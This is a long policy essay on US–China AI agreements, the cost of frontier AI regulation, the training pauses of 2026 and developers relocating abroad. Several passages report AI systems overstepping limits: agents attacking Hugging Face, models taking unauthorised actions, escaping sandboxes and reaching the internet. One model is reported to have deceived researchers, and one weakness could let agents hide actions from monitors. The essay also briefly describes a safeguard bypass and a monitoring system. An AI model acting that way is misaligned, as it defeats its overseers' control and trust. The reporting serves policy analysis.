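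This is more than the two countries had in the summer, and a working incident channel could stop one of them from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. But none of it limits how either country trains or releases models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Trump said afterwards that "whoever wins SI wins". The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

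### Whether countries could check each other

Critics doubt that either country could tell whether the other was keeping an agreement. Inspections have long been hard to negotiate. The Soviet Union objected to them during much of the Cold War, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency took thirteen years to agree on its model for inspections.

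Belfield replies that countries can verify a lot without inspectors. The arms treaties of the early 1970s relied on satellites, overflights and seismographs, and large AI data centers are easy to see. To learn what the chips inside are doing, an auditor could send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run, and the auditor wouldn't learn anything else about the developer's work.

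These methods are better at finding chips than at checking whether developers take safety precautions. A satellite can't show whether a developer tested its model for dangerous abilities, and a limit on large training runs wouldn't cover some of the progress that comes from post-training. The two governments would also have to agree on what makes a system unsafe, a requirement that The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) lists among the obstacles to a joint framework.

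Checking also shows rivals how close they are to each other, and this knowledge is dangerous in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors. The danger is smaller when an agreement stops rivals from cutting safety in response. Sharing test methods, as Bessent proposes, carries less of this risk than sharing test scores.

### Whether a country would cheat

A country could sign an agreement and keep developing in secret. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their best models for some time before release, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. Rules on reporting internal models, like California's, would therefore help an agreement last, if both countries had them and could trust the reports.

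The main deterrent against breaking an agreement is that the other country can start racing again. This threat works if cheating brings a modest lead that a rival can win back. But if recursive self-improvement turns a few months' lead into a permanent one, the other country would resume racing too late to catch up. The people most worried about a permanent lead therefore have the strongest reason to want an agreement, but also to distrust one without close monitoring.

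### What the last country could demand

A country can demand a lot in return for joining an agreement that is worth little without it. In the race example, how much B can demand depends on who commits first. When only A has a strict law, B gets 0.5, and joining the common rule would reduce that to 0.4. B would want compensation, and A could provide it and still gain, since its own value would rise from 0.25 to 0.8. But if A's law takes effect only once B has the same rule, B's alternative is a world with no rules, which is worth 0.3 to it, so B should join without compensation. A country can therefore bargain better with a conditional law than with one already in force, although the conditional law doesn't protect it while it waits.

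Small countries would have little bargaining power under Belfield's plan, because chip producers could refuse to supply any country that held out. China is harder to bring in. Belfield expects the new agency to consist of American allies without China, partly because the allies would fear Chinese espionage. Washington already denies China the best chips, so its only leverage is an offer to sell them, which may lose value over time. Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it is allowed to buy because it is building its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But he also thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. If so, a serious offer of better chips would still be worth a great deal to Beijing.

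## How much regulation slows AI development

A safety law can slow AI development in four ways. Frontier developers spend money and staff time on compliance. They may have to hold back a finished model until someone has checked it. The law may limit training itself, by stopping a run or requiring safeguards that use compute. It may also deter people from founding or funding new companies. These effects differ enormously in size, and the laws now in force can cause only some of them.

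| Effect | Current laws that can cause it | Proposals that would add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost | All the binding frontier laws, with Illinois adding a yearly audit from 2028 | The FRONTIER Act's audits and reports |
| Delay before release | China's, which requires an assessment and registration first; in Europe and the United States, only the time needed for tests and paperwork | Dario Amodei's plan, under which regulators could block a release |
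| Limits on training | None stops a run directly, but Europe's risk and security duties can make training dearer | The FRONTIER Act, Amodei's plan and the Sanders–Casar pause |
| Investment that never comes | Potentially all of them, but Europe's most, since its safety duties have no revenue threshold | Any law without an exemption for small companies |

A law also slows a developer only to the extent that it requires more than the developer already does. OpenAI and Anthropic tested their models for dangerous abilities before any law required it, so a duty to test slows them much less than it would slow a company that had never run such tests.

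How specifically a law is worded also affects how much it slows developers. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad principles, such as a duty to make models safe, with specific rules, such as a requirement to run a particular test. Specific rules tell developers what to do, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but leave developers unsure what the regulator will accept. The paper recommends starting mainly with principles, partly on the assumption that frontier developers can handle this uncertainty. That assumption is reasonable for a company with hundreds of lawyers but not for a start-up.

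### The cost of compliance

If a large developer hired 200 people solely to comply with AI laws, at $400,000 each per year, and spent another $20 million a year on outside auditors, compliance would cost it $100 million a year. That is a high estimate for laws that mostly require tests, documents and reports. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $100 million is 0.25% of what Anthropic would spend on them in a year. It is 0.2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed for 2026.

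Compliance is a much heavier burden for a small company because documenting a model costs about the same however much the model earns. A company that spends $20 million a year on compute and needs ten compliance staff at $250,000 each, plus a $500,000 audit, would pay $3 million, or 15% of its compute budget. The American state laws would spare this company nearly all of that cost because its revenue is far below $500 million. In Europe, it would avoid the safety duties only if its models stayed below the compute threshold and the Commission didn't consider them dangerous.

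The best-known published estimates are for a different part of the EU's AI Act, the rules on "high-risk" uses such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical €170,000 high-risk system, and that verifying compliance would add another €3,000 to €7,500. That year the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, calculated that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. Researchers at CEPS, the think tank whose study the Commission had used, replied that the Center had misapplied their figures. Their estimate of a cost of up to 17% applied only to companies that built high-risk systems and had no suitable procedures in place, and the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk.

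Neither estimate predicts what a frontier developer will pay, because the 2021 draft didn't include the duties on general-purpose models. But the dispute shows that such totals depend heavily on assumptions about how many systems a law covers and how much of the work companies would have done anyway.

Safeguards that use compute can cost far more than paperwork. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system the company built after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors.

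If a law required such monitoring for a quarter of what a developer does with its chips, the developer would lose 5% of its compute. At Anthropic's rate of spending, that is worth $2 billion a year, twenty times the compliance budget above. But frontier developers add chips so fast that the loss would delay them only slightly. OpenAI's compute grew seventeenfold in two years, or about fourfold a year. A developer growing at that rate would make up the lost 5% in about two weeks, and one that doubled its compute each year would need about four. Either developer would stay that far behind where it would otherwise have been, but the delay wouldn't grow with each new model.

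Safety work also takes skilled people away from other projects. In the month before it launched Claude Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from several teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). No frontier law required that transfer. A law that required similar transfers might slow a developer more than one would expect from the salaries, because few people can do this work.

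### Evidence from other kinds of regulation

Laws on frontier AI are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on innovation, but economists have studied older rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the closest large example because it put new duties on technology companies in only one region.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. Relative to American companies, European ones made 17.6% fewer deals a week, and the average deal raised 39.6% less money. This conflicts with Abiri's claim that investment flows towards regulated markets. But the study covers only the first few months, when investors knew least about how regulators would enforce the law.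 If investors moved money from European companies to American ones, the comparison also counts that money twice, as a loss for Europe and a gain for the United States.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, 2022) examines 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It finds that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of the market, it estimates that in the long run both app use and the benefit to consumers would be about a third lower than without the law. The loss is so large because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so some of the apps that never appear would have been hits.

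Neither study is much evidence about the companies that now lead in AI. Most app makers earn little, so modest legal costs can make them give up. Those costs are trivial for OpenAI and Anthropic, and investors kept financing them after California passed its law. The studies are more relevant to companies that don't exist yet. If the next important AI developer is as hard to recognise in advance as the next popular app, a country whose rules deter half of founders could lose a great deal. But the expense of building a frontier model already limits who can try.

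French labour law allows a more precise test, because many of its requirements apply once a company reaches 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen compared French companies on either side of that threshold. Companies just below it were noticeably less likely to innovate. They also responded less when demand for their exports rose, presumably because growing would have taken them past it. The economists estimate that the rules are equivalent to a 2.5% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.4%. They found the loss only in incremental innovations, not in radical ones.

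California, New York and Illinois have created a similar threshold at $500 million in revenue. A developer just below it could in theory limit its growth to avoid the duties, but this seems unlikely, because a company with $490 million in revenue and a model near the frontier expects to earn billions and would not give that up to avoid publishing a safety framework. The French result is a better warning about much more burdensome rules, such as a long wait for approval that applies only to companies above a certain size.

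Studies of environmental rules are more reassuring. Abiri cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which concluded that these rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage innovation in cleaner technologies. Polluting industries resemble frontier AI in that both have large companies with expensive equipment, for which compliance is a small part of total costs. But the innovation that environmental rules encourage is mostly in reducing pollution. By analogy, AI safety rules might lead to better safeguards, but these wouldn't make up for slower progress in the models' other abilities.

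Together, these studies give more reason to worry about small and new companies than about the current leaders. They measure investment, market entry and patents, but not how many months a rule adds to a product's development.

### Why Europe is behind

People who think regulation holds back AI usually point to Europe, where companies have repeatedly launched AI products later than elsewhere. Google opened its chatbot Bard to American and British users in March 2023 but to EU users only in July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had raised questions. Meta postponed its AI assistant in the EU in June 2024 at the same regulator's request and launched it there in March 2025. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones until spring 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology platforms.

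All three companies made these decisions before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Data protection and competition law caused the delays, or at least were the reasons the companies gave. The delays affected European customers. Bard's late release in Germany didn't delay the training of Google's next model, although Google did lose some revenue and user feedback.

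Mistral, Europe's leading developer, is a more relevant case. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined dozens of other business leaders in July 2025 in asking the EU to postpone the AI Act's main obligations for two years, so he evidently considers them a burden. But lack of money is a far larger problem for Mistral. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, a very large sum for a European start-up, in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. That sum would pay for less than three weeks of compute at the rate Anthropic was spending a year later. A compliance bill of $20 million a year would be about 1% of the amount raised.

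The AI Act applies to every general-purpose model sold in Europe, so OpenAI has the same duties there as Mistral. The fixed costs of complying are a bigger burden for Mistral because it is smaller. Mistral also can't threaten to leave Europe as easily as OpenAI can, since Europe is its home market. But the Act doesn't give American companies an exemption that would explain their lead.

Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, described the other explanations in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. The EU attracts about 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for the United States. EU companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as US companies. The European market is also fragmented, so a start-up that expands from France to Germany or Spain faces new languages, tax rules and customers. The International Monetary Fund has estimated that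 the remaining barriers between EU countries are equivalent to a tariff of about 45% on goods and 110% on services. Draghi also blames regulation, counting around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators of digital networks.

Most of these problems are older than the AI Act, and Britain's history suggests how much the shortage of capital mattered. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014, four years before the GDPR took effect (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). In 2018, a House of Lords committee heard that Britain had little investment in AI compared with the United States and China.

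After Britain left the EU, its government promoted a "pro-innovation" approach that relied on existing regulators, and it never passed a law on frontier models. Britain still has no independent frontier developer, so avoiding the AI Act was not enough to produce one, even in a country with excellent researchers. The British case doesn't rule out data protection law as an obstacle, because Britain kept the GDPR's main rules. Leaving the EU also cut British companies off from part of their market, which may have offset some of the benefit of lighter rules.

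Researchers would need to compare similar start-ups inside and outside the EU, before and after August 2025, to separate the effect of the AI Act from these older problems. There is little data so far, and the worldwide boom in AI investment makes it hard to interpret. Still, regulation of frontier models is very unlikely to be the main cause of Europe's lag, because Europe was already behind when the Act passed and the difference in capital is much larger than any plausible compliance cost.

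### The delays of 2026

Several frontier developers stopped training or withheld models in 2026. The lengths of these delays are better evidence than studies of apps or French factories, because the delays happened at the companies that develop frontier AI.

| What stopped | How long | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Public access to Claude Fable 5 | 19 days, June 12 to July 1 | US government, through export controls |
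| Training of OpenAI's newest models after the Hugging Face attack | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until August 28 | OpenAI |
| Parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release | "Several weeks" before September | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments | Several weeks; some still paused on August 31 | Anthropic |
| Training and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models | 11 days, ending October 1 | OpenAI |
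| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17 | OpenAI |
| First stage of training Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Anthropic |

The government caused only the suspension of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on June 9, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Three days later, it received an order that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

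The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. It also says that government testers found its safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both claims come from a company that had a lot to lose in the dispute. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to several security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but the filter wrongly flags more harmless programming requests than the old one did.

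The order relied on export control law rather than a frontier safety law. It came from an administration that opposes strict AI regulation, ten days after President Trump set up a voluntary system for reviewing models. So a country without frontier legislation can stop a frontier model overnight, and developers may find this harder to plan for than a published rule. Anthropic responded by asking for a "durable, transparent process" for government decisions about releases. The order stopped customers from using the model but didn't require Anthropic to stop training new ones. It may have slowed research a little, since foreign employees lost access to the company's best models.

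The US government also used informal pressure, asking OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Such a request can delay a wider release without a binding order.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then let each project resume once it was secure. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards) on the newest models it planned to release. The company wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

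OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company held back its largest planned run, which restarted on August 28, and delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections against cyberattacks. Early evidence had suggested that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help, and by September 1 OpenAI had concluded that it could. OpenAI cites its own safety standards, not any law, as the reason for these decisions. A White House official said that the company had "voluntarily informed" the government of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

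California's law may still have had an indirect effect. OpenAI's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards on a model as capable as Astra. California can fine large developers that break their published frameworks, so OpenAI might have broken the law if it had released Astra without those safeguards. But companies can also weaken their own promises. Axios notes that in February Anthropic rolled back a commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control over it.

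Anthropic nevertheless paused some training that summer after three incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by August 31. Some environments, the simulated settings in which models practise, still needed manual review, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

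In September OpenAI paused again, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. With the two-week pause in the summer, this makes 25 days of pauses in training its most capable models, or about 7% of a year. Some work continued during the summer pause, which covered only reinforcement learning on models intended for release.

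OpenAI also gave up a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October and released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an improved Astra. The real loss was probably smaller, because they got a later version.

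These delays lasted from 11 days to several weeks, and each company kept working on other things. Most of the delays also benefited the developer, which used them to repair systems that its own agents had broken out of. A law that required the same repairs would have added almost nothing to the delays at OpenAI or Anthropic, though it might have slowed a less careful competitor. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successors is longer than any delay in the table with a known end date.

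The pauses may also understate how long good repairs take, because each company decided for itself when to resume. In October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If a law had required outsiders to confirm such repairs before training resumed, OpenAI's 11-day pause would probably have been longer.

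## Whether a developer can move to a country with weaker rules

The pauses of 2026 delayed developers by days or weeks. Moving abroad to avoid such delays would make sense only if the move set a developer back less than the delays would, and if the old country's rules no longer applied after the move. In *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, Stein-Perlman (2023) called these two questions particularly important and asked readers for answers. Since then, several companies have threatened to move and one well-known AI start-up has moved, but no frontier developer is known to have left its home country to escape a safety law.

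### What a developer would have to move

The times below are rough estimates for a large American developer.

| What moves | How long it takes | Which government can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | A few months | The United States, if a foreign company is buying the developer |
| Staff | Weeks for a small team, a year or more for thousands of people | The host, by refusing visas; some home countries, by barring people from leaving |
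| Training clusters | One to three years to build new ones | The United States, through licences for chips sent abroad; the host, through permits and power |
| Model weights | Hours | The United States, through export controls |
| Investors | They can usually stay where they are | The United States, if the developer moves to China |
| Customers | They don't move | Any government whose residents use the model |

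Moving a developer's legal seat abroad is mostly paperwork. Shareholders can vote to place the developer under a new foreign parent company, but if they still own at least 80% of the parent, American tax law treats the parent as American. If a foreign company buys the developer instead, a government committee can review the purchase for up to 105 days, and the president can then block it.

Copying the weights is even easier. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive or can be sent over a fast connection in about half an hour. But the government can forbid the transfer. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes a Biden rule that would have banned exporting closed models' weights to American adversaries. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025. A year later it used export controls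 to bar every foreign national from Claude Fable 5. It could presumably use the same controls to keep a developer's weights in the country.

A developer's staff can refuse to move. They have families and mortgages, and in San Francisco a nearby competitor would hire many of those who wanted to stay. Investors are less of an obstacle, because an American fund can own shares in a company in Singapore or Abu Dhabi. It couldn't follow a developer to China, because American rules in force since January 2025 bar investment in Chinese companies that train very large models.

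Training clusters are the hardest to replace. In 2024 xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days, which the industry considered extraordinarily fast. Those chips provided about a seventeenth of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. OpenAI rents its chips, and in October 2025 it committed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft. A developer could move its head office and keep renting the same American data centers, but the American government would still have power over its training runs.

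A gradual move is more realistic. OpenAI's compute grew seventeenfold in two years, so more than 90% of what it had at the end was less than two years old. A developer growing that fast could leave its old chips where they were, put all the new ones in another country, and have most of its compute there within two years. It would need export licences and a host with gigawatts of spare power. The host might also want to avoid a dispute with the United States. Singapore, for instance, is working with the United States on a way to help enforce American chip controls, according to The Business Times' *Daily Debrief*. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's post, Lukas Gloor names Canada and Mexico as good places for large data centers, but thinks Canada would be fairly likely to copy a reasonable American law.

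A developer that lost one year of progress by moving would need more than eight years to make it up if the rules at home delayed it by six weeks a year, or two years if they delayed it by six months a year. The laws now in force delay a developer that already tests its models by far less than six weeks a year, so moving to escape them would not be worthwhile, though a ban or a long pause could change that.

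### Laws that apply wherever a developer is based

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including companies based elsewhere. It also covers foreign companies that provide or use an AI system (a finished product such as a chatbot) if the system's output is used in the EU. If OpenAI moved to Singapore and kept its European customers, it would have the same duties under the Act.

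Under the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models (2025), a developer puts a model on the market if it sells access over the internet, builds the model into an app or uploads it to a public catalogue for download. A developer that never sells a model may still be covered if it uses the model for internal work that is essential to a service it provides to others. A foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU before it starts selling there. The duties begin with the first stage of training, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), so a developer can't avoid them by training a model abroad and then selling it in Europe.

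The guidelines also cover models that reach Europe indirectly. Suppose a developer in Singapore sells a model only in Asia, and a customer there builds it into a product and sells that product in Europe. The developer is responsible for the model unless it has clearly ruled out use in Europe, in which case the duties pass to the customer. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's courts ultimately decide what the Act means.

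Companies may still look for ways to obey the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose, and *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes some. A company could run its AI outside Europe and have employees there read the output before they make decisions about Europeans. It could then argue that nobody in Europe had used the output of an AI system. That might help a company that screens job applicants, but it wouldn't help a developer whose customers talk to the model directly. Copyright is a more practical gap, because it is unclear whether European copyright law covers training that takes place elsewhere. Yew and colleagues found little evidence of companies trying such methods, though the Act was still very new.

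The Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no money or staff in Europe. Its power to order a model off the market is harder to escape, because a company that wants European revenue has to keep selling there.

The American state laws work in a similar way. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute it used to train a model and doesn't require it to have an office in the state. New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates wholly or partly in New York. Both laws would probably still apply to a developer that moved from San Francisco to Texas but kept its customers in California and New York. The developer could argue in court that a state may not regulate business outside its borders, but in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though nearly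 all the farms were in other states.

Rules on training and internal use, such as the ones Amodei proposes, are easier to escape by moving. If Congress applied such rules only to work done in the United States, a developer could do the work abroad. Congress could prevent this by making the same rules a condition of selling in the United States, wherever the developer worked. Few developers could afford to give up American customers. Whether developers relocate may therefore depend more on how a law is drafted than on how strict it is.

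### The Brussels effect and its limit

Anu Bradford, the Columbia University law professor who coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012, gives five conditions under which companies will follow European rules everywhere. The market must be large, its regulators capable and its rules strict. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move, such as consumers. Finally, it must be impractical or expensive for a company to make one product for Europe and another for everyone else. Tax laws are easier to avoid than consumer rules because a company can move its profits to Ireland while its customers stay in Germany.

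Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied this to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They tentatively concluded that parts of the AI Act would probably change products outside Europe, especially those of large American technology companies whose systems the Act calls high-risk. They also expected other governments to copy some of the Act. Their argument about the cost of separate products fits frontier models well, because a developer can easily give Europeans a different consent form or a stricter filter but is unlikely to train a second frontier model for them. If European rules require the developer to assess and reduce risks during training, customers everywhere get the resulting model.

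A company can also withhold some or all of its models from Europe. In 2024, Meta decided not to offer its new multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, to European companies and developers. It blamed unpredictable regulation, mainly of personal data. Meta kept building the models in the United States and didn't have to move anything. A strict market rule can therefore leave Europeans without a model and have no effect on how the developer trains it.

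Leaving Europe is expensive for a company that already earns a lot there. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a fifth of it from Europe, would give up $10 billion a year by leaving, while the largest fine for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models would be $1.5 billion. It would do better to comply, or even to risk a fine, than to leave, unless the rules forced it to weaken or delay its models everywhere. A developer with few European customers would lose little by leaving, so the Brussels effect is weakest for companies that sell mainly in China or only use their models internally.

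### Threats to leave Europe and California

On May 24, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that his company would try to comply with the AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. He thought the draft went too far. Two days later, after criticism from European politicians, he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company announced an office in Dublin that September and signed the EU's code of practice in 2025.

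Altman had threatened to leave a market, not to move his company, which was based in San Francisco. He made the threat while the draft law was being negotiated. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the draft and that some of its proposed changes ended up in the European Parliament's version. A company can gain from threatening to leave even if it never would.

A similar dispute arose in California in 2024 over SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut those models down. OpenAI wrote in August that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state, and Bloomberg reported that the company had paused talks about more office space in San Francisco. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that leaving would not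 help, because the bill covered any developer that did business in California. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September, so OpenAI's warning was never tested.

SB 53 was a better test a year later, though it was a milder law. Anthropic supported the bill, and both OpenAI and Anthropic still have their head offices in San Francisco. OpenAI did consider leaving California in 2025, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, but over the state attorney general's review of its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. When the attorney general allowed the restructuring in October, he announced that OpenAI had promised to stay in California. In December 2025, xAI sued the state over a different law, which requires developers to describe their training data.

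Companies sometimes move out of California. In July 2024 Elon Musk said he would move the head offices of SpaceX and X to Texas, citing a state law about transgender pupils. But a move between American states needs no visas or export licences, and a frontier developer that moved to Texas would still be subject to federal law. These cases suggest that developers prefer lobbying and lawsuits to moving, at least while the rules are as light as California's.

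### Manus moves from China to Singapore

Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, is the clearest case of an AI company changing countries. Manus, launched in March 2025, is an agent that browses the internet and writes reports for its users. Butterfly Effect had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until that summer, when it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The move took months, and Meta bought the company for about $2 billion in late December.

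China's commerce ministry announced in January 2026 that it would look into the deal. In March officials called the two founders to Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, according to Reuters reporting cited by Quartz (2026). On April 27 China's planning agency prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to reverse it. By then Meta had built the technology into its own systems and the investors had been paid. The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms* reports that Beijing gave the companies several weeks to restore all the Chinese assets and remove any data and technology that had gone to Meta.

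Meta complied and cut Manus off from its data in June, when Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). By July, the Chinese technology company Tencent and Manus's original investors were planning to buy Manus for at least $2 billion (The Business Times, *Tencent in talks to become Singapore-based AI startup Manus' largest shareholder*, 2026). Manus said in September that it was independent again.

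Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* reports that Manus raised more than $500 million in October. Two investment firms, Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, led the round, and Tencent also invested. Press reports valued Manus at $4 billion, twice what Meta had paid for it. The company is still based in Singapore but is hiring teams to make products for the Chinese market. Both founders appeared at a product launch in Singapore in September.

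Beijing reversed the sale to Meta but not the move to Singapore. It could reverse the sale because the founders were Chinese citizens who came when officials called them, and because the technology had started in China. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* says the decision has had a chilling effect on Chinese founders. The American government would find it harder to keep a company's founders in the United States, but it has similar power over technology and foreign purchases.

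Manus is weak evidence about frontier developers. It built its agent mainly on other companies' models, so it had no large training cluster to leave behind. Moving to Singapore made it easier to deal with American investors and customers, and wasn't an escape from a safety law. If Manus's home government could undo the sale of such a small company months after it had left, the home government of a company like OpenAI would probably try much harder to keep it.

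### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

People who expect AI to move abroad can point to Bitcoin mining. Miners run specialised computers that compete to add the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's record, and the winner gets new coins. Like AI developers, they need special chips and cheap power. In May 2021 Chinese leaders announced a crackdown on mining, and provinces began to close the sites.

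The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates where miners are from the internet addresses they use:

| Share of the world's mining power | Before the ban (spring 2021) | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 44% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |

The network's total power fell by 38% in June 2021, and miners took roughly six months to replace what China had shut down. But about half of China's share stayed or came back. The Cambridge researchers think China's share never actually fell to zero, despite the reported figure, and that many miners hid behind foreign internet addresses until they felt safer. China's share was still about 14% in October 2025, according to the data company Hashrate Index.

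This is the best evidence that computing can move quickly, but bitcoin mining differs from AI development in several ways. Most importantly, mining machines needed no export licence. Chinese companies made most of them, and an owner could ship them in containers to Texas or Kazakhstan. An American developer would need permission to send its best chips to many countries. Miners could also spread their machines across many sites, because each machine works almost alone and needs only a slow internet connection, while a large training run needs thousands of chips with very fast links between them. Miners also had no customers to keep and needed few skilled staff.

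Miners also had a stronger reason to leave than AI developers do. China banned mining altogether, so a miner who stayed and obeyed the law earned nothing, whereas a developer under SB 53 can stay and keep earning billions. Kazakhstan, one of the host countries, ran short of electricity and cut miners off in early 2022, which helps explain why its share of mining fell. A small country might not have enough spare power for a frontier developer either.

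### Ships under flags of convenience

Shipowners often register their ships in countries other than their own. According to UN Trade and Development, the UN's trade agency, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's shipping capacity, while owners in Greece, China and Japan hold about 40%. Most ships on those three registers have little other connection to the country whose flag they fly. An American company runs Liberia's register from an office in Virginia.

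Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, expects AI owners to escape rules as shipowners have. He argues that this should be easier with software, because ships are large and easy to track. He imagines a company in Bermuda that licenses a model from Ireland, runs it in a Brazilian data center and sends the profits to Guernsey.

Changing a ship's flag moves only its legal seat, which is also the easiest thing for an AI developer to move. A shipowner benefits because tax, wages and working conditions on board depend largely on the flag. No major frontier AI law depends on where a developer is registered, so an AI company would gain much less from registering in Liberia.

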